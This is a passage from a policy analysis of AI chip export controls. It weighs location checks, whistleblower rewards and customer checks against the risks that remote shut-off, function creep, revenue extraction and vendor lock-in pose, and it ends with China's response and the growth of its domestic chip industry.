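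However, American officials need the consent of the owner, and usually of the local government, to inspect a foreign data centre, and asking for it can alert the owner in advance. BIS could make the owner's consent a condition of the export licence. Avellar would reserve on-site visits for high-risk exports because they take so much labour, and suggests that private auditors could carry them out if BIS set up a scheme to accredit them.

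Investigators can also track the shipment rather than the chip. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that US authorities had hidden tracking devices in shipments they considered likely to be diverted. A device in the crate can track chips in transit and in storage, where ping-based location checks are weakest. But investigators can use these devices only on a few shipments they already suspect, and a smuggler who finds one can throw it away.

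Partner governments can stop shipments at their own borders. In 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits to export American AI chips, and it later intercepted $12.2 million worth of servers declared as electrical components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). The interception kept the servers from reaching their buyer, which a ping cannot do. But their value was only about 0.4% of the gap in the trade figures for 2024 and 2025.

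#### Rewards for whistleblowers

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate passed in May 2026, would give people who report AI chip smuggling a share of the resulting fines. If the government collected $250 million from a server company, for example, an informant who received a tenth would get $25 million.

Informants can provide details that a missed ping doesn't reveal. An employee who fills a warehouse with dummy servers, for example, knows that they are fake, who ordered them and where the real ones went. One good tip can also expose years of earlier shipments. Informants' rewards cost taxpayers little because they come out of money that offenders pay.

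The incentive to inform is weaker where the government can't collect a fine. A clerk at a Hong Kong shell company with no assets has little to gain by informing on it, and may have a lot to fear. Rewards are therefore most promising for schemes that involve established manufacturers, distributors and cloud companies. In the Super Micro case, where the accused include a senior figure at an American company, a well-paid informant might have exposed the alleged scheme early.

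#### Checks on buyers and cloud customers

A location check can't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might run cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster whose operator has ties to China.

People in China could gain access to advanced chips that never leave the United States. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* identified two Chinese-owned Nvidia customers in California. Their ownership doesn't prove that either company gave anyone in China access to its chips, but a rule for exported chips wouldn't apply to chips that stayed in California.

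Only checks on the customer can address this. Avellar recommends that exporters use software to search corporate records for hidden owners, and compare a buyer's stated use for the chips with its actual line of business. These checks work before the sale, but they can't detect a buyer who changes its behaviour later, which is when a location check becomes useful.

The new licensing rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), relies heavily on such checks. It requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership. Data centres that already supply large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. Data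 centres will therefore have to know something about what their customers are running as well as who they are, and they may lose business by asking.

#### Tools that companies adopt voluntarily

Both CNAS and IAPS urged chip designers to introduce location checks themselves. Nvidia has taken a step towards this by deciding to require its Fleet Intelligence tool for foreign neoclouds. If Nvidia carries out its plan, the checks that the tool already provides shouldn't be counted as a benefit of a law. A law would still extend checks to other customers and chip makers, have someone independent run them, and stop Nvidia from dropping them when they became inconvenient.

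A voluntary scheme is quicker to start and easier to fix, but it leaves in place the conflict of interest that CSET wants a certified third party to remove.

### From a flagged chip to a smaller danger

A location check usually finds a diverted chip after it has gone and can't bring it back, but it can help enforcers prevent later shipments. Suppose a front company plans to buy 10,000 chips a quarter for two years, or 80,000 in all. If missed location checks led BIS to cut the company off after six months, it would not get the remaining 60,000. If its customers then replaced half of those through other smugglers, the checks would have prevented the diversion of 30,000 chips.

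Location checks by themselves only detect violations, as Avellar stresses, so their value for enforcement depends on BIS acting quickly. According to Epoch AI, BIS put a hold on shipments to the front company in the Super Micro case long before the indictment made the allegations public. Cutting off a suspicious buyer can therefore be much faster than prosecuting one, if BIS notices the buyer in time.

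The effect on security is smaller still. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI compute. If location checks had halved smuggling from the start, and nothing had replaced the missing chips, China would have about a sixth less compute. Parrack's figures suggest that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, so Chinese labs would work about 9% more slowly, losing around one month a year. With no smuggling at all, they would lose about two months a year. China could also run proportionately fewer copies of its models, which might matter more to its armed forces.

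A delay of a month or two a year is worth having if it costs a few million dollars, though it is modest compared with how campaigners describe the smuggling problem. It is also probably an upper limit, because Chinese companies can replace at least some of the missing chips by renting compute abroad where the new rule allows it, buying from Chinese manufacturers, or buying American chips legally. Tang and Tran conclude that selling H200s to China helps its AI companies make up for their shortage of compute in the short term. When a lab buys an H200 under licence instead of a smuggled one, that reduces smuggling without reducing the danger.

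Enforcement would still matter for buyers that BIS refuses to license, such as military laboratories. But many of their known orders are for a few dozen chips or fewer, and a few dozen missing chips are very hard to tell apart from chips that have simply broken down or have slow connections.

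## The power that controls give to governments and chip makers

Even if it never leaks private data, a chip-level control gives someone power over someone else's machine. A government may use that power for purposes nobody approved, an attacker may steal it, and a chip maker may use it against customers or competitors. These risks are harder to measure than the price of a ping server, so the best evidence is how governments and companies have used similar powers.

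### How a control acquires new uses

A common complaint about technology is function creep, in which a system that people accepted for one job ends up doing a different kind of job, through steps too small to attract much notice. Koops (2021) noted in *The concept of function creep* that hundreds of publications a year used the term but that nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. He defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative" change in what a data-processing system is properly for, which makes the change open to dispute. According to an abstract that The Living Library reprinted, this change of kind separates function creep from ordinary innovation.

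Suppose a government requires location checks to catch chips that smugglers take to China. It might then do the following:

1. It adds two more countries under arms embargoes to the forbidden list.
2. It adds a country with which it has a trade dispute.
3. It passes the location records to the tax authority, which is looking for undeclared data centres.
4. It tells chip makers to withhold software updates from any chip that fails the check.

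The first step extends the system's existing use. The second changes its purpose, although officials could describe both steps in the same words. By the fourth, a tool against smuggling also serves trade policy, tax collection and punishment, without any change to the chips' design.

New uses are tempting because they are cheap to add once a system exists. IAPS put the cost of a ping system at under $1 million, and nobody would have built one for a use worth $50,000 a year. With the system already in place, the same use requires only adding a line to a list. Some extra uses would be welcome, such as helping a data-centre owner recover stolen chips.

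According to an essay from the AI Now Institute, people should expect function creep rather than treat it as an exception, because the ability to take on new functions is a core feature of these systems. That seems right for a control that officials can update remotely, such as FlexHEG or a chip that accepts signed rule changes, but wrong for a connection limit that the factory sets permanently. A buyer should therefore judge an updatable control by everything its operator could make it do, not only by its initial rules.

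### The Clipper chip

Critics of location checks often bring up the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page that supports location checks, describes the chip as a classified programme that used secret algorithms and put special decryption keys in the hardware. Security experts argued that the keys would weaken the encryption and that criminals could exploit them too, and the government abandoned the project after a fierce public reaction.

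The Action Fund gives three reasons for rejecting the comparison with Clipper. A ping check needs only a software update, whereas Clipper needed new hardware. The ping software can't read what the chip is working on. And companies would run the checks openly, telling the government only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

The second reason is the strongest, and it refutes the claim that location checks repeat the Clipper chip. The first can also be used as an objection, because a later software update could change what the first one installed. The arrangement described in the third reduces what officials see, but it does so by having chip makers run the checks, and they have their own interests.

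Clipper is also poor evidence of function creep. Officials wanted access to private communications from the start, and the government dropped the device before it could be used for anything else. If anything, the case supports Vipra's advice on timing, since the opposition succeeded before people depended on the chip.

### A security control that became a source of revenue

US policy on chip sales to China shows that officials can change what they use a control for. In April 2025 the government stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling certain AI chips to China, citing national security. Fortune (2025) reports that in August President Trump confirmed the companies could sell them and would give the government 15% of the revenue, down from the 20% he had first wanted. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi objected that this made American security principles "negotiable for the right fee", according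 to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

The bargaining resumed over the more powerful H200. Jensen Huang told House members on 1 December 2026 that Trump had first asked for 50%, and that he himself had suggested 15% and accepted 25% (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified under oath the next day that the president was "casting around" and asking what a fee of 5, 10, 15 or 25% would do (Gooding, 2026, *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*). Teter said the reason for the H200 share was that more money should go to the Treasury (Bardella, 2026, *THE AGENDA*). The negotiation was over how much the seller could afford to pay, which has little to do with how dangerous the chips are.

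The government collects its share of H200 sales to China through an import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so Nvidia could ship them straight to China, but the January 2026 rule requires them to go to the United States first, where a laboratory tests whether they exceed the permitted specifications. They incur a 25% tariff on arrival. Chips for nearly every use inside the United States are exempt, so the tariff may fall only on chips that will be re-exported. The Congressional Research Service cites press reports of a widely accepted view that the testing takes place in the United States so that the government can collect the money. If that's true, the government is using a technical security check to raise revenue, which is very close to what critics of chip-level controls fear.

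Taking a share of the sales doesn't make the chips any safer. A defender could say that the chips were only moderately dangerous and that selling them kept Chinese companies dependent on American technology. Those might be good reasons to allow the sales, but they don't justify taking a share.

Still, this was not function creep as Koops defines it, because the change was not imperceptible: the president announced it at a press conference. The sums have also been small so far. Teter testified that Nvidia paid nothing on its few H20 shipments because "there's no regulation, no statute, there's no nothing." In July 2026 the head of BIS called H200 shipments "trivial", according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). In August Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China, as Stan reports in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China,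 but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026).

The potential sums are much larger. Cameron reports that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s to Chinese companies by November 2026. At an assumed $30,000 each, a 25% share would bring in about $4.4 billion, nearly ten times the administration's budget request for BIS. That much money gives a government a reason to approve sales that its security officials might otherwise refuse.

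The law only partly restrained the government. The Export Control Reform Act forbids fees in connection with export licences, the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* finds no precedent for an export fee. Those rules gave Nvidia grounds to refuse the 15%. The government then turned to an import tariff, and the Congressional Research Service is unsure whether the courts would allow it.

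The companies that pay the charge may not want to challenge it in court, because if they won, the government could refuse the licences and they might lose their sales. Two Nvidia shareholders sued in January 2026, but they asked for company records and did not try to overturn the arrangement. Dong (2026), in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, argues that competitors, cloud providers, other chip customers and perhaps some states could bring a case instead. The same difficulty would arise with any control that depends on an official's permission, because people who will need permission again will hesitate to challenge the official's decisions.

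All of this happened with ordinary export licences, so keeping controls out of chips would not prevent it. But a licence inside the chip would give the government more bargaining power, because it could make demands after the sale. Suppose a Malaysian company is considering buying 100,000 chips at $30,000 each. If the US government asks for too large a share beforehand, the company can walk away. Once the company has spent the $3 billion, it would pay almost anything short of what the chips earn to keep them running. If the chips need a new licence every month, the government can raise its price every month. Economists call this a hold-up problem. A location check alone doesn't create one, because the chips keep running regardless of the result.

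### When someone else gets hold of the switch

Remote shut-off is dangerous even if the government never abuses it, because someone else may gain access or an official may use it by mistake. Energy meters raised this problem before chips did. In 2010 Britain was planning to replace its 47 million gas and electricity meters with "smart" ones that suppliers could turn off remotely. According to *Who controls the off switch?* (2010), a post on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper, suppliers wanted this ability so that they could move non-paying customers to prepayment without a court order.

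In a paper with the same title, Anderson and Fuloria, of Cambridge University, describe a possible attack. The attacker takes over the control centre, orders every meter to cut the supply, and then changes the meters' cryptographic keys so that the supplier can't turn them back on. Electricians have to bypass the meters by hand, some homes go without power for weeks, and people die of cold or because their medical equipment fails. The attacker could be a hostile state, a terrorist group, a criminal demanding a ransom or a former employee with a grudge.

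A catastrophe could happen without an attack. Anderson and Fuloria point out that an internet provider can repair 100 routers in a few hours after a bad software update, but that the same mistake in 8 million meters would be catastrophic. They also worry that those meant to control the switch could misuse it. A future government might cut off families' power in the early evening for missing an energy-saving target, though they saw no immediate threat of this.

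A similar switch in AI chips would cause less suffering at first. A hospital that uses AI to read scans still has radiologists, and a bank that uses it to spot fraud can go back to slower checks. A laboratory might lose a few weeks of work. The harm would grow as these institutions came to depend on AI and gave up their older methods. Many of them rent computing power instead of owning chips, so a command to one large data centre could affect many of them at once.

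Chips disabled by sabotage would be harder to restore than electricity meters. Someone can bypass a dead meter with jump leads, though this is dangerous. The designer of a chip meant to resist smugglers must make such workarounds as hard as possible, so the stronger the protection, the longer honest owners would take to recover from sabotage.

Expiring licences also have the wrong default when something fails, because a chip stops unless someone renews its licence, whereas a meter supplies power until someone orders it to stop. An attacker could therefore shut down chips by disabling the renewal server, without stealing any keys. If one million chips had 39-day licences with evenly spread expiry dates, about 26,000 chips would stop on each day of the outage.

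Rohlf (2024) stresses that a good design makes the attacker break each chip separately. If all the chips share a software flaw, an attacker who finds it can break every one. Rohlf is writing about buyers who want to escape a control, but the point applies equally to saboteurs. He expects hostile states to try to steal the source code and to search the chips' built-in software for flaws.

Anderson and Fuloria suggest several safeguards for meters, and most of them have an equivalent for chips:

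| Safeguard for meters | Equivalent for AI chips | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fourteen days' notice before a customer moves to prepayment | The chip warns its owner and runs for another fortnight | A smuggler gets the fortnight too |
| A limit on how many meters anyone can take over in a day | A limit on how many chips anyone can stop in a day | It slows a justified shutdown of a very large project |
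| Shared control, so that two bodies must act together | Two or more signatures to stop a chip | Either body can block an urgent order |
| A backup key in a vault, to override a stolen one | The same | An insider may be able to misuse it |
| A reserve supply that the customer can switch on | A period at reduced speed before the chip stops | Diverted chips get the reserve as well |

The daily limit on shutdowns looks the most promising, because enforcement would involve far fewer chips than sabotage. With a limit of 1,000 chips a day, a regulator could stop 10,000 diverted chips in ten days, but a saboteur would need nearly three years to stop a million, long enough for someone to notice. The limit works only if chips run by default. It can't protect a chip whose licence runs out, because that chip stops without anyone sending an order.

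Recovery keys are harder to get right. Anderson and Fuloria consider building the keys of all six big British suppliers into every meter, so that if one supplier lost its key, the others could rescue its customers. But they point out that a thief with any one of the six keys could spread an attack the same way. Chips would add another problem, because a key that restarts sabotaged chips would also restart smuggled ones. Anderson and Fuloria advise designers of backup keys to study the 1990s arguments over "key escrow", the storing of spare keys with a third party. Clipper was part of those arguments, so the comparison fits remote shut-off much better than it fits location checks.

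A location check avoids nearly all of this. The Action Fund points out that a chip under a ping check would keep working as before even if someone moved it, and the bill the group supports rules out requiring a kill switch. That may not settle foreign suspicions. Fortune reports that China's internet regulator has already questioned Nvidia about whether H20 chips allow tracking and remote shut-off.

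Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, warns that tracking itself would create a "global digital footprint" that exposes sensitive sites and gives hackers a target. The Action Fund replies that the check would use channels that chips already have for proving their identity. Hoefer's worry seems exaggerated for the pings, which locate a chip only to within 20 to 50 miles. It is more serious for the register that lists where each chip is supposed to be, because a thief who copied it might get a list of addresses.

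### Chip makers' control after the sale

Someone who buys a printed book can lend it, resell it or tear out the pages without the publisher's permission. In *The End of Ownership*, which Vipra draws on, the law professors Aaron Perzanowski and Jason Schultz describe how digital goods have eroded this kind of ownership. Sellers argue that customers hold only a licence, which lets the seller restrict or delete what they paid for. Rohlf makes a similar comparison on technical grounds, writing that chip controls are designed and enforced much like digital rights management, the locks on films and software.

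Nvidia has already limited what people can do with its consumer chips. In late 2017 it changed the software licence for its GeForce gaming cards to forbid most use in data centres, for which it sold other chips at several times the price. The cards still worked there, but the owner would be breaking the licence. In 2021 it went further with the GeForce RTX 3060, whose software detected when the card was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum and roughly halved the mining speed. Nvidia sold separate chips to miners.

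Nvidia said it wanted to keep the cards available for gamers, who were struggling to buy them, and gamers may well have benefited. But the company was able to restrict how customers used their own cards without a government order or special hardware. The limit on mining was also fragile. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released a version of its software without it, and by 2022 miners had found ways around it.

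#### Separate prices for separate buyers

With a reliable lock, a maker can charge customers different prices without worrying that those who pay less will resell to those who pay more. This isn't always bad for buyers. For example, 100 cloud companies might each be willing to pay $30,000 for a chip and 100 universities $12,000, with a production cost well below either price. If the maker must charge everyone the same price, it takes in $3 million at $30,000 and $2.4 million at $12,000, so it charges $30,000 and the universities get no chips. If it can lock the cheaper chips to university use, it sells to both groups and takes in $4.2 million.

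The same lock is harmful when the maker uses it to raise prices for customers who have no alternative. Nvidia could plausibly do this, since it has few competitors and many customers have written their software for its chips.

#### Resale

Second-hand chips are a cheap source of computing power for start-ups and universities. If a chip costs $30,000 and sells for $15,000 after three years, its first owner has paid a net $15,000. If the maker can refuse to transfer the chip's licence to a new owner, buyers might offer only $5,000, which would raise the first owner's net cost to $25,000. The maker gains because used chips no longer compete with its new ones.

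When a chip is resold, a location check only requires someone to record the new owner and address. The maker doesn't have to approve the sale, and the rule should say so explicitly, because a requirement to report sales could easily become a requirement to get permission first.

#### New competitors

Security features cost a large firm less per chip than a small one. If a secure design costs $100 million, a company that sells 5 million chips spends $20 on each, while a newcomer that sells 50,000 spends $2,000. An open design that any firm could copy, as Petrie and colleagues recommend for FlexHEG, would shrink the gap.

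Exempting small firms, the usual remedy for such costs, works badly here. As Rohlf points out, a control gives no protection unless every sufficiently powerful chip has it, because a hostile buyer will choose one that doesn't. Hoefer adds that lawful companies would bear most of the burden of compliance, including time spent on false alarms. That burden should be modest for location checks, though it might be heavier for a small cloud company with a slow network than for a large one.

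### How much evidence there is of harm to competition and research

Vipra does not measure the harm she expects controls to do to new competitors and academic research. Her evidence comes mainly from digital locks on films and software. She also cites Bob Young, then the head of the open-source company Red Hat, who wrote that computer hardware had advanced faster than software because hardware was freer. Young had a commercial interest in that conclusion, and hardware and software differ in many other ways that could explain the gap.

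The entertainment comparison is only partly convincing. Sellers lock films to protect sales, so they have a strong reason to make the locks restrictive. Chip makers have less reason to make location checks restrictive, because the checks are meant to catch smugglers and annoying ones would drive customers away, at least if those customers had a good alternative. An expiring licence is closer to Vipra's examples because it gives the maker direct power over the customer.

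The AI chip market became highly concentrated without controls built into chips, so the controls can't be the main cause of that concentration. But concentration makes them riskier, because a customer whose supplier misuses an expiring licence needs another supplier, and few firms make comparable chips. On this evidence, licences could plausibly harm competition and pings are fairly unlikely to, though nobody can say how large the harm would be. A government could learn more by recording resale prices and the number of new chip makers before and after it introduces a control.

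Supporters also reply that the controls would affect very few chips, at most one in 400,000 by Sastry and colleagues' estimate. This is a good answer to people worried about controls on their phones, but it is less reassuring about power over the economy, because a few data-centre chips can serve a very large number of people.

Their other reply is that similar features are already on sale. Rohlf mentions Intel's remotely enabled processor functions and Nvidia's "confidential computing", which seals off a customer's work from outsiders. The Action Fund adds that companies such as Nvidia already collect data on power and temperature that reveal more than a rough location would. These examples show that customers accept some remote features and that some of the drawbacks exist whether or not Congress passes a law. But customers choose confidential computing for their own protection. They would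 have a reason to attack a mandatory control, which protects others from them. In a later survey, *Smart meter security*, Anderson and Fuloria observe that systems are much harder to protect when the people involved have conflicting incentives.

### Who writes the rules

Governments need chip makers' help to design any of these controls, which gives the companies influence over the result. For example, Evans (2026), in *What Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales*, reports that a senior Commerce Department official asked the lawyer, Teter, to help work out the terms on which Chinese companies could buy H200 chips. Teter sent a draft to the prospective buyers and included their edits in a proposal to the government. He also said he knew of no checks by Nvidia inside China on where the chips had gone.

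The companies that the conditions were meant to restrain helped to write them. Some of this has an innocent explanation, since the seller and the buyers know best which conditions are workable, but there was a risk that the companies would make the conditions too weak. Vipra has a different fear, that companies will make controls too strong and use them against competitors.

Chip makers also have a good deal of power already. In testimony excerpted in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript* (2026), Teter discusses how Nvidia put Megaspeed, the Singaporean company with the missing chips, on its own block list, although the company was on no government list. Most people would approve of that decision, but Nvidia made it privately. If location checks become routine, a company could be blocked in the same way just because a slow connection made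 a ping fail. It would keep its existing chips but might be unable to buy more, so it would need a way to see the evidence and appeal to someone other than its supplier.

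## Distrust abroad and the growth of rival chip industries

A chip-level control can do harm even if nobody abuses it, because foreign governments may believe that someone will. They may refuse to sign agreements that depend on it, or spend heavily to build chips of their own. Some of this harm is to security, because a government that no longer supplies a rival's chips loses a way to slow that rival down.

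### What a government can't prove about its own chips

Suppose the United States puts a location check in every AI chip it exports and promises that the check does nothing else. Vipra points out that other countries couldn't verify that the chips have no hidden access known only to Washington, or that the United States isn't making uncontrolled chips for itself.

Hidden access is hard to rule out because the circuitry for it could be tiny. An unauthorised block as small as the licence-checking blocks in Petrie's design would use about one in two million of an H100's transistors. A software update could also add a new restriction to a chip that had passed inspection. Publishing the source code helps only if the buyer can confirm that the chip runs that code and nothing else.

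To rule out secret chips, inspectors would have to account for every chip made. Few factories make advanced chips, so a full count is conceivable, but small errors would matter. If the factories made 10 million AI chips a year, a count accurate to within 1% could miss 100,000 of them. That many H100s, at the speed assumed earlier, would perform 10²⁶ operations in 39 days, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming a systemic risk.

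Older chips also make an agreement harder. By the CSIS estimates given earlier, China had about 4.6 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025, and the United States had about three times as many. Almost none of them contain a control that the other side could rely on, so an agreement would have to cover them some other way or wait for them to wear out.

American officials would have the same doubts if the positions were reversed. It's hard to imagine the Pentagon accepting a Chinese chip with a location check, even if Beijing promised that the check was harmless. According to Vipra, the United States, China and Russia have all banned some foreign technology from government work.

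### Whether jointly run controls could do better

The CNAS report that proposed operating licences takes a more hopeful view, arguing in a passage Vipra quotes that controls in hardware could "widen the space of possible [international] agreements". Two rivals might both prefer a limit on the largest training runs, yet each might refuse to stop first because the other could secretly carry on. If each could detect a violation by the other within a month, keeping its promise would put it at most about a month behind, a much easier risk to accept than falling a year behind.

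Both sides would have to run such a system. Each could inspect the other's designs, as Petrie and colleagues envisage for FlexHEG, and pick finished chips at random to take apart. If every chip had a hidden feature, a skilled inspector would need to examine only one. If one chip in 1,000 had it, an inspector who examined 100 would have about a 10% chance of finding one, but the cheating side would control very few chips.

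Vipra replies that trust has to come first, by which she means political trust rather than trust in the technology. Even a perfect instrument needs two governments willing to install it. She adds that one-sided attempts to deprive other countries of a general-purpose technology can hardly be expected to create that trust.

Arms control offers some evidence for each side. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union let inspectors watch the gates of each other's missile plants, although neither trusted the other's word. That counts against a strict version of Vipra's claim. But the treaty followed two years of summits between Reagan and Gorbachev, roughly the order she recommends.

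Her objection is much stronger against one-sided controls than against joint ones. Governments need enough trust to start building a joint system, but the buyer of a chip with a one-sided control must keep trusting the seller for as long as it uses the chip. If the United States first introduces location checks to enforce an embargo on China, Chinese officials are unlikely to accept the same technology later as neutral. Joint controls are also still a proposal, so rivals have no working system to test.

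### The H20 dispute

The mere proposal of controls built into chips was enough to cause a dispute. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Washington had lifted its restriction on sales of the chip only weeks before. The regulator cited claims, which it attributed to American experts, that the chips could reveal users' locations or be disabled remotely.

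Beijing also wanted to discuss American plans for location tracking, as Bloomberg Law's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reported. A senior US official confirmed the following week that the government was discussing possible changes to the chips' software or hardware. No law required such a control at the time.

Nvidia strongly denied that the H20 had any backdoors. Tang and Tran report that the company has since developed location software, which it says is not a "kill switch" and can't disable a chip. These assurances may well be true, but Beijing can't confirm them from a press statement, and a government that suspects Washington of planting hidden access will also suspect that Washington could order Nvidia to keep quiet.

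China also had a commercial reason to warn about the chips, because it wanted its companies to buy Chinese ones. The companies don't seem to have been very worried. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that by the end of October 2026 sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, a weaker product that US rules allow, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. Buyers who seriously expected a remote shut-off would probably not pay triple for chips on the unofficial market, since those would be the first to be disabled.

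### Beijing's limits on the H200

The H200 provides a better test of what China wants, because Washington has agreed to allow its sale there. The H20 is about a sixth as powerful, according to Tang and Tran. Rules that BIS issued in January 2026 require exporters to certify that the sales won't delay American orders and that total shipments to China won't exceed half of equivalent shipments to US users. Buyers must also keep out unauthorised remote users. Some researchers estimated that the policy would let Chinese companies buy just under 1 million H200s, and by May Washington had approved sales to ten companies.

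Beijing then held the chips up. AsiaOne reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November, awaiting permission to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The 600,000 figure is best treated as rough, because it comes from two unnamed people and slightly exceeds the number of H200s Washington is known to have approved. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a House committee's finding that the Commerce Department approved 879,000 chips, including AMD's, for sale to Chinese buyers in the six months to May 2026.

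China has been selective about which foreign AI chips it lets in. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. Officials reportedly sometimes approved foreign chips only if the buyer also bought Chinese ones, in a "70:30" ratio. They also told companies they could import limited numbers of H200s to train models, but should prefer Chinese processors for running those models.

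Reuters attributes these limits to worries about depending on American technology, but the import rules don't show how much of that caution comes from fear of hidden controls. Beijing may mainly want to protect Chinese chip makers, and admit foreign chips for training because Chinese ones are weakest there. Admitting them for training also makes sense if Beijing mainly fears a remote shut-off, because a company can restart an interrupted training run more easily than it can replace a service that millions of people are using.

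American conditions on the sales may have added to that fear. Tang and Tran argue that stricter customer checks raise a country's counterintelligence concerns and give it more reason to rely on its own computing power. Sending every H200 through a testing laboratory in the United States probably adds to those concerns, since a Chinese security official could reasonably wonder what else is done to the chips there.

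Beijing also makes no distinction between types of control in its public statements. In July 2026, its embassy in Washington condemned a plan to add three bills to the annual US defence bill, warning of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). One of the three, the Chip Security Act, would require location verification. In November, a foreign ministry spokesman called the new licensing rule for five countries "typical economic coercion" (Lin, 2026, *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion': Chinese foreign ministry*).

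On 9 December another spokesperson, Mao Ning, said that China "firmly opposes" the defence bill's provisions on China and accused Washington of "weaponizing" trade and technology, as Xinhua's *China opposes U.S. Congress including negative China-related content in defense policy bill* (2026) reported. She was answering a question that mentioned the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act but not location checks, according to Sputnik's Chinese-language report *中国外交部：坚决反对美国防授权法案夹带涉华消极内容* (2026). Her answer therefore shouldn't be read as a reaction to chip-level controls in particular.

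### Buyers outside China

CSIS forecasts that governments and companies in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe may turn to other suppliers if American chips contain compliance features. It supports this with an analogy to the American F-35 fighter rather than with sales figures. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the jet, partly because of US control through its software, though cost and a wish for strategic autonomy also played a part.

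Distrust of American chips makes buyers switch only if they have a good enough alternative. A country that rejects the F-35 can buy a European jet, but the alternatives to Nvidia are weaker. Suppose a company in the Gulf is planning to spend $3 billion on chips and thinks there is a 2% chance each year that Washington will disable them, or about 10% over five years. Leaving aside lost business, the company could justify paying up to $300 million extra for equally good chips without the risk. If the rival chips cost the same but did half the work, it would have to buy twice as many and spend another $3 billion, which would make sense only if it was almost certain to lose the American ones.

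CSIS expects companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel to benefit by offering neutral chips. But a French designer would probably need TSMC to make its chips, and American export rules apply to foreign factories that use American technology. As Vipra notes, this would allow the US government to demand hardware controls in chips that no American company designed. A buyer who wanted to avoid these rules entirely would need chips made without American technology, which China is trying hardest to produce.

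So far, the debate about tracking hasn't driven customers away. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up 110% from a year earlier. Sales to AI clouds, industry and other enterprises nearly tripled, according to secwatch.observer's filing summary, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Foreign buyers had known about the H20 dispute and the proposals in Congress for more than a year. But Nvidia made these sales before it announced that it would require location checks for foreign neoclouds, so those companies' orders in 2027 will be a better test.

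Even so, governments are trying to reduce their dependence on foreign AI technology. Chatham House calls recent American policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and advises US allies and other middle powers to be careful about relying on AI technology they don't control. It sees the growth of "sovereign AI" projects, in which countries build AI systems under their own control, as a response to that unpredictability. Vipra notes that India, China and the EU are investing in RISC-V, a free design for the interface between a chip's hardware and its software, which reduces their dependence on licences from companies such as Arm and Intel. But RISC-V doesn't give countries the factories to make chips, and a national data centre full of Nvidia chips is still subject to any controls built into them.

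In South-East Asia, export licences, or the prospect of them, have done the damage. Data-centre deals in Malaysia stalled because investors feared new American export restrictions, and the Malaysian government has been working with Washington against smuggling. There is no sign that a location check would have worried anyone there as much.

### How far China's chip industry has got

China's move away from US chips is well under way, though estimates of its speed vary. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the export bans. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports that the research and brokerage firm Bernstein put Nvidia's share at about 40% in 2025 and forecast a collapse in 2026. The market researcher IDC found a slower decline, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei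 reaches 28%* (2026).

| Who | Period | Nvidia's share in China | Huawei's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | Before the bans | About 95% | Not given |
| Bernstein | 2025 | About 40% | About 40% |
| IDC | First half of 2026 | 34% | 28% |
| Bernstein (forecast) | 2026 | About 8% | About 50% |

IDC's and Bernstein's figures for Nvidia's share of the Chinese market can't both be right if they measure the same thing. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips in the first half of 2026, down 44% from a year earlier, and 572,000 from Huawei, up from just over 300,000, according to ifeng's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Nvidia's 34% share implies a total market of about 2 million chips in those six months. Even if Nvidia had sold nothing more all year, Chinese companies would have had to buy about 6.5 million other chips in the second half for its share to fall to Bernstein's 8%. Most likely,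 the two firms count different products, or one measures money and the other units. IDC doesn't say which Nvidia chips it included.

Nine of the 11 Chinese makers that IDC tracks shipped more chips than they had a year earlier. Huawei is the largest, followed by Alibaba's chip unit with 7% of the market, Cambricon with 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin with 4% and Hygon with 3%. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, puts Chinese makers' combined share above half of the market.

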